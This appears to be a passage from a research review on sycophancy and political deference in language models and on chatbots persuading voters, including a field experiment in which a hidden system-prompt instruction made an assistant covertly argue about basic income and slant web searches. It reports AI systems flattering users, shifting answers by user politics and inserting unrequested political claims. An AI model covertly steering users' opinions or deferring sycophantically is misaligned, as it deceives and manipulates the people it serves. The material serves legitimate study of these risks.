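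In an experiment with 200 participants, receptive rewrites of human replies scored 1.5 points higher on a seven-point quality scale than the originals, which reached the same verdict. Participants who thought the user was in the wrong also preferred the rewrites. But asking a model to sound more receptive can also change its judgement. A direct instruction raised Claude's deference score from 0.47 to 0.56. When Claude wrote its answer first and then softened the wording, the score was 0.48. The researchers haven't tested this on political questions, where a user's party might have more influence than their side in a quarrel.

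Whether a political shift is a fault depends partly on the question. If a model tells one user that a tax cut will pay for itself and another that it won't, it has misled at least one of them. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues worry that people on opposite sides will receive systematically different accounts of the same issue. But many political questions depend on values, and a user who mentions hers may want to know which policy fits them. A chatbot can help her without deferring if it states the condition, as in "If you care most about air quality, the closure makes sense," which it could say to anyone. Few of the tests distinguish this kind of answer from a recommendation that changes with the user without stating the condition.

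Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object to the word "sycophancy" because it describes flattery meant to win approval, and none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the models' replies that way. They also argue that tests with invented users may misclassify personalisation as sycophancy. They prefer terms such as "agreeableness bias" where no human judges are involved.

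Later studies have partly answered this objection. Jain and colleagues had users rate the explanations, and several other teams checked samples of their automated scores against human ones. But human ratings can't replace comparing the answers given to different users. Someone who sees only their own answer can't tell whether a user with different politics got the opposite one, and they may just enjoy being agreed with. People could judge better if they saw both answers.

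### From questionnaires to conversation

Many of these tests force a model to choose an answer from a list, whereas in conversation it can hedge or decline. Forcing a choice can exaggerate the shift, but it doesn't always. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, loaded terms made the open-weight models switch sides in 24.0% of multiple-choice comparisons and 9.8% of free-text ones. Slanted premises, however, usually had a larger effect in free text.

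*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) came closer to ordinary use, with 7,500 scripted conversations. It varied the user's politics, whereas developers' own tests of political even-handedness tend to vary the slant of the request. Each invented user revealed a political position while chatting for seven turns. The user then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a straight answer. Two AI judges scored the answers on abortion from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal). An answer that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal.

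| | Answers that took no position | Average score when it took one, from the most conservative to the most liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | None |

Most of the models usually avoided taking a side, which a multiple-choice test can't show. The shift in GPT-5.5's answers is the most reliable result in the table because the model nearly always took a position. DeepSeek's range is large, but it comes from the minority of conversations in which the model took a position. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else, so the user's politics more clearly affected whether it gave a view than which view it gave.

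How far a model shifted towards the user depended as much on the subject as on the model. All six adapted to the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were capable of going along with a user. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept to their positions whoever was asking, and Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. Grok also continued to accommodate the user's views when the user first raised gun control.

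Asking a model questions without any prior conversation may understate how far it shifts in a longer exchange. DeepSeek drifted further towards the user with each statement about abortion. By the fourth statement, before any direct question, its replies averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals. But Timoneda's users stated their politics much more plainly than the students in the study by Jain and colleagues, many of whom revealed little about their politics to the models. Timoneda also tested the closed models through APIs, and the consumer apps may add their own instructions.

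The shifts are therefore likely to be largest for people who talk to a chatbot about their politics, and those people can't easily detect them. Timoneda points out that when Claude declines to answer a liberal, that person has no way of knowing that a conservative got a reply.

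## Tests of whether models give way to arguments

Models also change their stance when a user argues with them. These changes are harder to judge than shifts caused by the user's party or choice of words, because they may be justified. On contested questions, nobody can say for certain which changes are justified, so tests on these questions mainly show how easily models change their stance and what causes the change.

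In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) asked four models (versions of Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Cohere's Command R) for the "correct opinion" on each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. GPT-4 wrote an argument for and an argument against each statement. After a model had rated a statement, reading the argument against it changed the rating by 0.96 to 1.44 points on average, and reading the argument for it changed the rating by 0.53 to 0.98 points.

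Those averages ignore direction, so a model whose answers varied at random would also score above zero. The models' average positions are more informative. When the argument came in the same message as the question, Mistral went from mild disagreement (−0.28) to agreement (+0.79) after a supporting argument, and to firmer disagreement (−0.58) after an opposing one. But a supporting argument left DeepSeek's average almost unchanged, and an opposing argument moved Llama's slightly toward agreement. The average moved in the direction of the argument in six of the eight comparisons.

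How readily the models changed position also depended on the subject. They hardly moved on whether their "race" had superior qualities or whether the state should concern itself with what consenting adults do in private. They moved readily on whether charity is better than social security and whether punishment should matter more than rehabilitation. In a second test, using arguments that people had rated for quality, Kaur found that the strength of an argument affected how often models moved in its direction. The models may therefore weigh arguments to some extent, rather than just agree with whatever they read last.

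### Reasons, emotion and leading questions

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the style of an argument matters. Three Qwen models and one Llama model, all open, each debated AI-written users over five turns. The users differed in political orientation, apparent expertise and whether they relied on logic, emotion or a series of leading questions.

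In one version, the user picked whichever side suited its politics. In the other, the researchers assigned the side, so users of every orientation argued both for and against each statement. For example, a radical left-wing user and a radical right-wing user might both deny that a company's only duty is to make a profit, the first citing the exploitation of workers and the second citing the damage to national industry.

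A panel of AI judges recorded whether the model had accepted the user's argument by the end and, if it started on the opposite side, whether it had switched. The table compares emotional appeals and leading questions with logical appeals, in percentage points.

| | Accepted the argument | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal, user picked the side | +6.5 | +1.8 |
| Emotional appeal, researchers picked the side | +3.0 | −0.1 |
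| Leading questions, user picked the side | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| Leading questions, researchers picked the side | +2.9 | +0.2 |

Emotional appeals won slightly more agreement than logical ones but converted hardly any more opponents. Much of the additional agreement probably came from models that had not initially disagreed. When the researchers rebuilt conversations from real arguments on Debate.org, a debating website, the differences between styles were small enough to be due to chance. They pooled the four models for these comparisons, so the results don't show whether Llama is more easily persuaded by emotional appeals than Qwen, for example.

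The expertise users showed mattered more than their style, but only up to the level of an informed citizen. Models accepted 41% of arguments from users who wrote a sentence or two of apparent common sense, 50% from users who wrote a coherent paragraph as an informed citizen might, and 51% from users who wrote like academics and named thinkers and research literatures.

Political leaning had a much larger effect than any of this. By the fifth turn, the models had accepted 68% of arguments for left-wing positions and 27% of arguments for right-wing ones. Even when users defended the same right-wing position, the models accepted 37% of arguments from left-wing users and 11% of those from radical right-wing users.

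Elbouanani and colleagues interpret this as greater receptiveness to left-leaning users. However, the users never stated their politics, which showed only in their arguments. A model that accepts an argument about workers' living standards and rejects one about national hierarchy may be responding to the content, as many people would. The preference also depends on training. The smallest Qwen model favoured left-wing over right-wing users by 13.1 points after further training on political articles from Wikipedia. When the matching articles came from Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, the gap was −1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

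Every kind of user was more successful after persisting. Acceptance of arguments for right-wing positions rose from 7% after the first turn to 27% after the fifth, and for left-wing positions from 40% to 68%. When the researchers assigned the side, each user had only three arguments, so at least two of the five turns contained no new argument. Some of the increase must therefore have come from users repeating the same arguments in new words or with new examples.

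### Slogans, name-calling and fear

The emotional users in that study still gave arguments. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) looked at cruder methods: slogans, name-calling, loaded language and appeals to fear. They asked six small open models to rate, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely), how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine and excerpts from news articles. Each model answered as a typical social media user, as a left-leaning one and as a right-leaning one.

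| Model answering as | Tweets without these techniques | Tweets with them | News without them | News with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.92 | 2.10 | 3.18 | 3.05 |
| Left-leaning user | 3.36 | 2.41 | 3.15 | 3.04 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.39 | 3.55 |

When playing typical users, the models mostly declined to endorse the tweets that used these techniques, but they rated news excerpts close to neutral on average. Giving a model a partisan persona raised its endorsement mainly when the persona was right-wing. The left-leaning persona rated all tweets a little higher than the typical user did, but not the news excerpts.

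The tweets with and without these techniques were different tweets, so a model may have rejected one because of its claim rather than its name-calling. To isolate the effect of a technique, researchers would need to write the same claim with and without it. The right-leaning ratings may also reflect a stereotype of what right-wing users like to share. Each model gave a single rating, with no earlier answer to compare it with, so the study measures approval rather than persuasion.

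### What persuades models and what persuades people

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models with people on the same arguments. The arguments came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. They then asked eight models, including GPT-5.5, to play the original poster and state whether each reply had changed their view.

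Half the replies had worked, so guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time. GPT-5.5 agreed with people most closely, but its agreement was still slight. Elbouanani and colleagues rebuilt real debates and found a similar result. When a model read both sides, it preferred the debater human voters had chosen in only 57% of cases.

Longer replies were more persuasive to both people and models, and replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility did best with both. But people responded better to replies that brought in something new, while replies that stayed close to the original post did better with models. Replies that relied on emotion alone had changed the poster's mind in 42% of cases and persuaded the models in 24%. Only about 60 of the 6,032 replies relied on emotion alone, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

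Emotion had a slight advantage in the five-turn debates, but that study tested something different. The emotional users there kept the substance of their arguments and changed how they expressed it, whereas the purely emotional Reddit replies gave no reasons. Both results would make sense if emotion helps a little when added to a reason but does poorly on its own.

Asking a model to play a stranger on Reddit is also an odd way to measure what persuades the model itself. When asked to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster, all eight models became much harder to convince. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly reported a change of view in 38% of its judgements as the poster, but in only 9% as an observer. The persuasion rate in a test like this therefore depends as much on the instructions as on the model.

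### Right and wrong changes of answer

A good reasoner should be persuaded by good arguments but not bad ones, so counting how often a model changes its answer doesn't measure how well it reasons. When questions have known answers, researchers can separate changes that correct an error from changes that introduce one.

For example, injuries on Station Road fell from 12 a year to 6, a drop of 50%. A user might argue for 60% after a model correctly answers 50%, or for 50% after it wrongly answers 60%. The table shows GPT-4o's results on questions of professional knowledge, from *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025).

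| | Model changes its answer | Model keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model says 50%, user argues for 60% | Wrong change (GPT-4o: 51%) | Right to hold firm (GPT-4o: 49%) |
| Model says 60%, user argues for 50% | Right change (GPT-4o: 85%) | Wrong to hold firm (GPT-4o: 15%) |

Tan and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions. If a model answered correctly, they argued for a plausible wrong answer over three turns, and if it answered wrongly, they argued for the right one. They repeated the question after each turn. GPT-4o answered 56% of all questions correctly at first and still had 27% right at the end, so it kept about half of its correct answers. That is a poor result, because the user was always wrong in those conversations. The paper says GPT-4o kept its correct stance in only 27% of cases, but that figure is a share of all questions, including those it first got wrong.

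Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, accepted 99% of the corrections but also gave up 97% of its right answers. The gap between the two rates is more informative than either alone, because it would be zero both for a model that always agreed with the user and for one that never changed its answer. The gap was 34 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2 for Llama.

The test also included questions where the right answer was the safe one. GPT-4o was far more rigid on these questions, giving up only 12% of its right answers but accepting only 26% of corrections. Llama gave up 94% of its right answers and accepted 72% of corrections, doing worse than a model that ignored the user.

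Even this method wrongly treats every argument for the right answer as a good one. If a user argued for 50% with nonsense, a model that wasn't convinced would count as stubborn, though it should still redo the sum. On political questions, researchers often can't fill in the table at all. They could instead give a model a sound argument and an unsound one for the same conclusion and check whether only the sound one persuades it.

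### Do models follow evidence or the look of it?

Tan and colleagues also compared different kinds of appeal. Every message began by stating the "correct" answer. One version contained only that statement, and the others added evidence, logic, an authority or an emotional plea. The table shows how often the models changed their answers by the third turn, averaged over knowledge and safety questions. "GPT" means GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the open models are seven small ones.

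| | GPT: right changes | GPT: wrong changes | Open models: right changes | Open models: wrong changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 78% | 32% | 84% | 76% |
| Evidence | 86% | 41% | 83% | 74% |
| Logic | 85% | 40% | 84% | 73% |
| Authority | 84% | 40% | 83% | 76% |
| Positive emotion | 80% | 34% | 81% or less | 66% |
| Negative emotion | 81% | 35% | 81% | 66% |

For the two GPT models, evidence and logic worked better than emotion. Compared with a bare assertion, evidence for a right answer raised changes to that answer by 8 percentage points, and evidence for a wrong answer, which had to be false or misleading, raised changes to that answer by 9. These models seem to have responded to the presence of evidence and not to its quality. The open models gave way to a bare assertion about as often as to anything else. Emotional pleas worked least well on them, especially in support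 of a wrong answer, though positive ones corrected 80% of their wrong answers.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, found that the same tactic could have opposite effects on different models. They argued with six models for the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, over as many as four turns, and measured how often each model kept a right answer. On general knowledge, claiming authority lowered this rate from 45% to 32% for Llama 3.3 70B but raised it from 9% to 27% for Mistral 7B. Adding statistics hardly affected GPT-4o mini on general knowledge, but on medical questions its rate fell from 43% to 28%.

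Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. Without any added tactic, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 resisted on 49% of questions on average, and the version with ten times as many parameters resisted on 33%. Asking models to state their confidence with each answer made them easier to mislead in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject.

None of the six models was among the most capable even in January 2026, and GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these rates describe earlier models and are not estimates for current chatbots. Newer models are not necessarily more resistant. On the safety questions, Tan and colleagues found that the later versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen were each easier to mislead than the one before.

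### Training models to hold firm

A model can learn to resist misleading arguments quite easily, but it may also stop accepting good ones. Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation, a method that shows a model pairs of replies and makes it more likely to produce the better one. They trained one version only on examples of rejecting misleading arguments, and another on examples of accepting valid corrections as well. For comparison, they told the original model to be cautious and critical.

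| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge: right changes | Knowledge: wrong changes | Safety: right changes | Safety: wrong changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 97% | 72% | 94% |
| Told to be cautious | 99% | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trained only to resist | 14% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Trained to resist and to accept corrections | 89% | 74% | 70% | 14% |

On safety questions, the version trained only to resist became almost impossible to mislead, but also almost impossible to correct. Balanced training worked much better on these questions, with the model accepting 70% of corrections and giving up only 14% of its right answers. On knowledge questions, however, it gave up 74% of its right answers.

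One likely reason for the difference is that safe answers have something in common that a model can learn. Before anyone argued with it, the balanced version got 89% of the safety questions right, up from 72%, while its score on knowledge questions stayed at about 37%. Training on how to respond to arguments can't teach a model the facts it would need to tell a good correction from a bad one.

Huang and colleagues trained all six of their models to recognise and resist persuasive tactics, using 400 examples for each. They also tried instructing models to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The table shows how often each model kept a correct answer when given arguments against it.

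| | Original | With the instruction | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33% | 60% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 39% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 25% | 12% |

A one-sentence instruction produced most of the improvement that training did in GPT-4o mini, and more than training did in both Llama models. GPT-4o mini's better result from training may not be due to the model itself, because the researchers trained it through OpenAI's service and trained the other models with a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

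The users in this test always argued for the wrong answer, so a model that ignored everything they said would score 100%. The 99% for GPT-4o mini could mean that it learned to recognise bad arguments, or that it rejects corrections as readily as the Llama trained only to resist. Testing it on valid corrections would show which.

### When people and models argue with each other

When a person and an AI debate, the AI may change its position more than the person does. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had Americans discuss everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS, with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to take the side opposite to the participant's. Each conversation lasted at least ten minutes. A control group read a fixed statement of the opposing case and could look things up online.

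| | Average change in the person's opinion | Average change in GPT-4o's stance |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot with personal information | 0.93 | 1.48 |

These are changes in either direction on a five-point scale. Debating GPT-4o changed people's opinions little more than reading the statement did. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that a conversation persuaded no better than a message. The control group had read an argument too, so people in both groups may still have been persuaded. In 89 of the 166 conversations, the two sides ended closer together mainly because GPT-4o had changed its position, and in 36 mainly because the person had.

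But GPT-4o was playing a role, so its movement might show either that it gave way to the participant's arguments or that it gradually dropped a position it would not have taken by default. Personal information may have increased the movement because it included the participant's written reasons, which gave GPT-4o the other side's case from the start. Changes of stance on either side were most likely in turns where participants told personal stories, but participants chose when to tell them, so the stories may not have caused the changes.

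Models' default stances also seem to matter in simulations where models argue only with each other. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 runs of small simulated social networks, each with 18 to 42 accounts controlled by copies of one model (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or one of two versions of Gemini 2.5). The researchers gave most accounts a starting stance on a policy and told one or two of them to persuade the rest over ten rounds of posting.

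With one persuader, 69% to 83% of the other accounts moved noticeably towards its position in the four sparser networks, and 22% to 52% did in the densest. With two persuaders on opposite sides, the average stance usually ended near the one the model gave when asked about the policy outside the network. If a campaign filled a forum with such accounts and faced an organised opponent, the outcome might therefore depend largely on how the company that made the model had trained it.

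Accounts with no instructions to persuade also passed arguments on. When two persuaders competed, reposts and quotations of the opposing side's arguments had a small but measurable association with later shifts in position in all four models. The accounts rarely acknowledged these shifts, announcing a reversal in only 0.18% of their messages and a softening in 12.4%. Someone reading only the posts would have missed most of the shifts that the researchers found by questioning each account after every round.

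## Persuasion in ordinary use: a field experiment and real campaigns

In the American survey experiments, chatbots moved about 20% of people to the side the chatbots argued for on immigration, but the researchers had paid everyone to discuss the subject. In ordinary use, people mostly ask chatbots about other things, so a chatbot meant to persuade them covertly has to wait for the subject to come up or raise it unprompted. Grok did the latter in May 2025, when it brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball. Velez and colleagues tested a subtler approach in a field experiment that ran from June to October 2026.

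### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and file uploads, so they could control its system prompt. The chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants got used to the platform by doing paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. They could also import their preferences from whichever AI they normally used.

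The researchers then randomly assigned the 3,160 people who were still active to one of three groups:

- A stealth group of 1,422 people, whose assistant now had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income.
- A control group of 1,106, who kept the ordinary assistant.
- An overt group of 632, who also kept the ordinary assistant but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

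Everyone could earn $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

The assistant had a hidden instruction to add one or two sentences for or against basic income to conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, at most once per conversation. For instance, if someone asked how to budget after losing a job, it might end its advice by saying that a regular payment to everyone would make periods without work easier to survive. When the mention came in a closing paragraph and looked forced, a second model deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

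The assistant had few openings to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then put an economics story in the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. Without those changes, reaching that share would have taken about 11 more weeks. Over the whole period, the assistant raised the subject in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

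| | Stealth, over eight weeks | Overt, in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on yes-or-no support (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation (median) | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The 1-point change in yes-or-no support is not distinguishable from zero, and the evidence for any stealth effect is borderline. The 95% interval around 0.034 SD runs from zero to 0.069, and the result is statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the argued direction. They also asked one question about basic income every week, and the answers showed no detectable effect in any week and no sign of one building up.

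### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Low exposure explains only part of the gap. If the hidden instruction affected only the 60% of people whose assistant mentioned basic income, its average effect on them was about 0.06 SD (0.034 ÷ 0.60), which is still only a sixth of the overt effect.

Velez and colleagues used a stricter definition of exposure in their own calculation, because a reply can mention basic income without arguing for or against it. Among people who answered the final survey, the instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share who had at least one conversation in which the model argued the assigned side. Dividing the stealth effect by 0.51 instead gives 0.068 SD per person reached (interval 0.000 to 0.136). The overt effect was about ten times the stealth effect. Reaching everyone would have roughly doubled the stealth effect, which leaves a fivefold difference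 among people who did get the message.

Some of that difference is probably due to timing. People in the overt group gave their opinions straight after their conversation, whereas someone in the stealth group might have read two sentences about basic income a month earlier. Among people who had a conversation with a suitable opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect. For a seven-day window, it was 0.087 SD. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the results, and the 24-hour group had only 623 people, but the pattern is what one would expect if the effect of a passing remark fades within days.

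The arguments were also short. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences naming basic income totaled 54 words, about a quarter as many as in a typical overt one. A user who had asked about budgeting might not have read them closely and had no particular reason to reply to them. The most persuasive conversations in the British experiment contained dozens of factual claims, too many to fit in an aside.

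The assistant's arguments against basic income were rarer and weaker than its arguments for it. It often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubts, but tended to skip the drawbacks when arguing in favour. Opponents of basic income, who heard arguments for it, moved 0.057 SD, while supporters, who heard arguments against it, moved 0.022 SD. In the overt conversation, supporters moved more than opponents (0.42 SD compared with 0.22 SD), so they weren't simply harder to persuade.

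It is less clear whether more hidden arguments would have helped. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would offer. The third of the stealth group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. People with more predicted openings were no more persuaded, which Velez and colleagues take as a sign that the message itself was weak. However, the average person in the stealth group had about 1.2 persuasive conversations, so if each one contributed equally to the 0.034 SD, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third. An experiment of this size could easily miss a difference that small, so the result counts against a strong effect of repetition but not a weak one.

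The models themselves could persuade people. Before the launch, 1,000 people on Prolific either discussed basic income openly with one of the two models or talked about something else. DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82.

### A subject people were paid to discuss

Another test on the same platform shows the effect a hidden instruction can have when users do discuss its subject. In the third week, before the basic income experiment began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, a hidden instruction had the assistant argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out the harms unless the user raised them, and steer web searches towards favourable studies. The other half received a balanced account.

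The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.168 SD (0.095 to 0.240), about five times the stealth effect on basic income. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and indistinguishable from zero. The assistant was better at playing down harms than at promoting benefits. People became less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, but no more likely to agree that it keeps friends and family connected.

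Velez and colleagues did not preregister this test, and its comparison group read a balanced account that may also have changed opinions. The subject and the strength of the instruction also differed from the main experiment. Still, the chatbot's aim was hidden in both tests, so concealment alone is unlikely to explain why the basic income arguments had so little effect. A hidden instruction seems much more dangerous when people have come to ask about the subject.

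Users don't often ask about politics. On the researchers' platform, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations, abortion in 0.04% and the 2026 midterm elections in about 0.7%. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which 0.51% concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics and social issues in the broadest sense came up in 5.75%. These are shares of conversations, so the share of people who ask about politics at some point in a campaign must be higher.

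### What users noticed

Trying to persuade users only one or two sentences at a time still made some of them suspicious. On five-point scales, the stealth group agreed slightly more than the control group that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also less willing to keep using it (by 0.14) or recommend it to a friend (by 0.13).

These shifts are small, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. But opinion about basic income moved even less, by about 0.05 points on a similar scale, so the instruction did more to put people off the platform than to persuade them. Their behaviour hadn't changed by the end of the eight weeks. The stealth group trusted the platform as much as everyone else did and sent about as many messages, though a weekly payment gave them a reason to stay.

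A company could have its model argue more forcefully, but that might annoy users. The researchers took 437 opening messages from stealth conversations, generated a reply to each under the overt instruction, and scored it and the original stealth reply with a model trained to predict what users prefer. The stealth replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. When the overt reply mentioned basic income, the difference was 0.76 standard deviations.

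### How far the result applies

The experiment covered one issue, which the researchers chose because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into talk about work and money. They expect an even smaller effect on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. The payments and the added economic topics probably also created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would.

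Other features of the experiment could make the result too reassuring. The instruction was restrained, and participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more wary. A company could also slant a model's answers on every political subject, or train the model to persuade instead of just adding a paragraph to its system prompt. Four weeks isn't long to build trust in an assistant, and some people will have used theirs for years.

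Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited enrolled, and those who did were more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters in general. They were less easily persuaded than the Prolific sample, even in the overt conversation (0.36 SD against 0.56 and 0.82). People who do online studies for money may be more open to persuasion, and the voters' opinions may have settled after weeks of answering questions about basic income.

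A very small effect can matter if it reaches enough people. Among 10 million voters, a 1-point shift would be 100,000 votes, although the interval runs from a loss of 160,000 to a gain of 370,000. That calculation also assumes the chatbot argues against each person's existing view. A company that wanted basic income to pass would have no reason to argue against basic income with the 60% of this sample who already supported it.

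### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

It is harder for campaigns to start conversations than for AI companies, because campaigns have no existing users. In the 2026 American midterms, some tried to do it by text message. Convos, one of the companies selling this service, builds each chatbot from a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). A person usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies (NPR, *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*). Convos advises campaigns to keep that first message to an introduction and a question.

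Nobody knows how many campaigns did this. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. In July 2026, it told NPR that it had reached about half of its target of more than 100 for that year. Another supplier, Vector Political, said its clients were reluctant to go public, partly to protect a competitive advantage and partly because they weren't sure how voters would react.

Some of these chatbots mainly record what voters care about and only sometimes try to change their minds, so a campaign could find them useful even if they persuaded nobody. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia. Parsi is "personally pretty against AI" but decided to use the chatbots to help people feel heard.

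The available figures mostly count replies. Vector Political told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. It also said it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both sets of figures could be right if voters received several texts each, or if the company didn't count replies such as "stop" as conversations. Tadepalli reports a lower response rate of 1.7% among the voters one campaign targeted.

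At that rate, a campaign that texts 100,000 voters gets 1,700 replies. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues before the 2024 election, the Harris and Trump chatbots each changed stated votes by very roughly 1.3 percentage points compared with no political conversation. If the texts worked as well on everyone who replied, the campaign would gain about 22 votes. On a less familiar question, such as a ballot measure, an effect of 20 points would gain 340 votes. Both estimates are high, because most people who reply soon stop and the effect would have to last until election day.

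Jessica Alter, whose organisation Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that overuse had already ruined political texting and that AI was a poor way to save "channels that people already hate".

### The cost of a persuaded voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that chatbot conversations cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. This is the best-known estimate, and Simon and Hedrih (2026) repeat it in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* It depends heavily on one assumption about how far survey results carry over to the real world.

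Chen and colleagues began with a survey experiment in which a conversation with Claude 3.5 and a three-minute video of a teacher both raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. A month later, each had an effect of about 5 percentage points. To estimate the video's cost per persuaded voter, they assumed it would have only 1% of that effect, or 0.05 points, when shown as an advertisement to people who hadn't chosen to watch it. At 5 cents per view, that comes to $100 per persuaded voter ($0.05 ÷ 0.0005).

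The researchers also measured the cost of getting someone to chat with the chatbot. They ran advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, first without payment and then for $1, and worked out the cost of recruiting people through Prolific. They divided the cost of a conversation by the 5 points, without reducing that figure for real-world conditions.

The 1% figure was the most pessimistic answer in a survey of 12 academics and campaign professionals. Their median answer was 14%. The last column of this table applies the median to both the advertisement and the chatbot. (The highest estimate here is $74 because the figures come from the 2025 preprint.)

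| | Cost of one view or conversation | Published cost per persuaded voter | Cost if both keep 14% of their survey effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, users from Meta paid $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, users from Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

Applying the same discount to both is probably unfair to the chatbot, because people who choose to have a conversation are at least paying attention. But even with no discount, the chatbot costs more per persuaded voter. If the advertisement costs $7 per persuaded voter, a $2.39 conversation would have to persuade about a third of the people who had it to match that. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since the people they recruited through Meta engaged with it less than those from Prolific.

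The estimate is also out of date because it uses Claude 3.5. The later models that Chen, Kalla and Le tested were about 50% more persuasive than a short campaign video on the same issue. Using them would lower the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter, but not by enough to reverse the comparison in the last column. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who came to support a tuition policy, not someone who switched candidates.

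Chen and colleagues conclude that traditional methods are also easier to use at scale. Their advertisement offering $1 for a conversation reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least twice, a rate of 0.9%. By their figures, though, the conversations would win about 440 votes per million people reached, compared with 500 for the YouTube video. These estimates are close only because of the 1% assumption. With the experts' median, the video would win about 7,000 votes per million.

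### Should the effects be visible by now?

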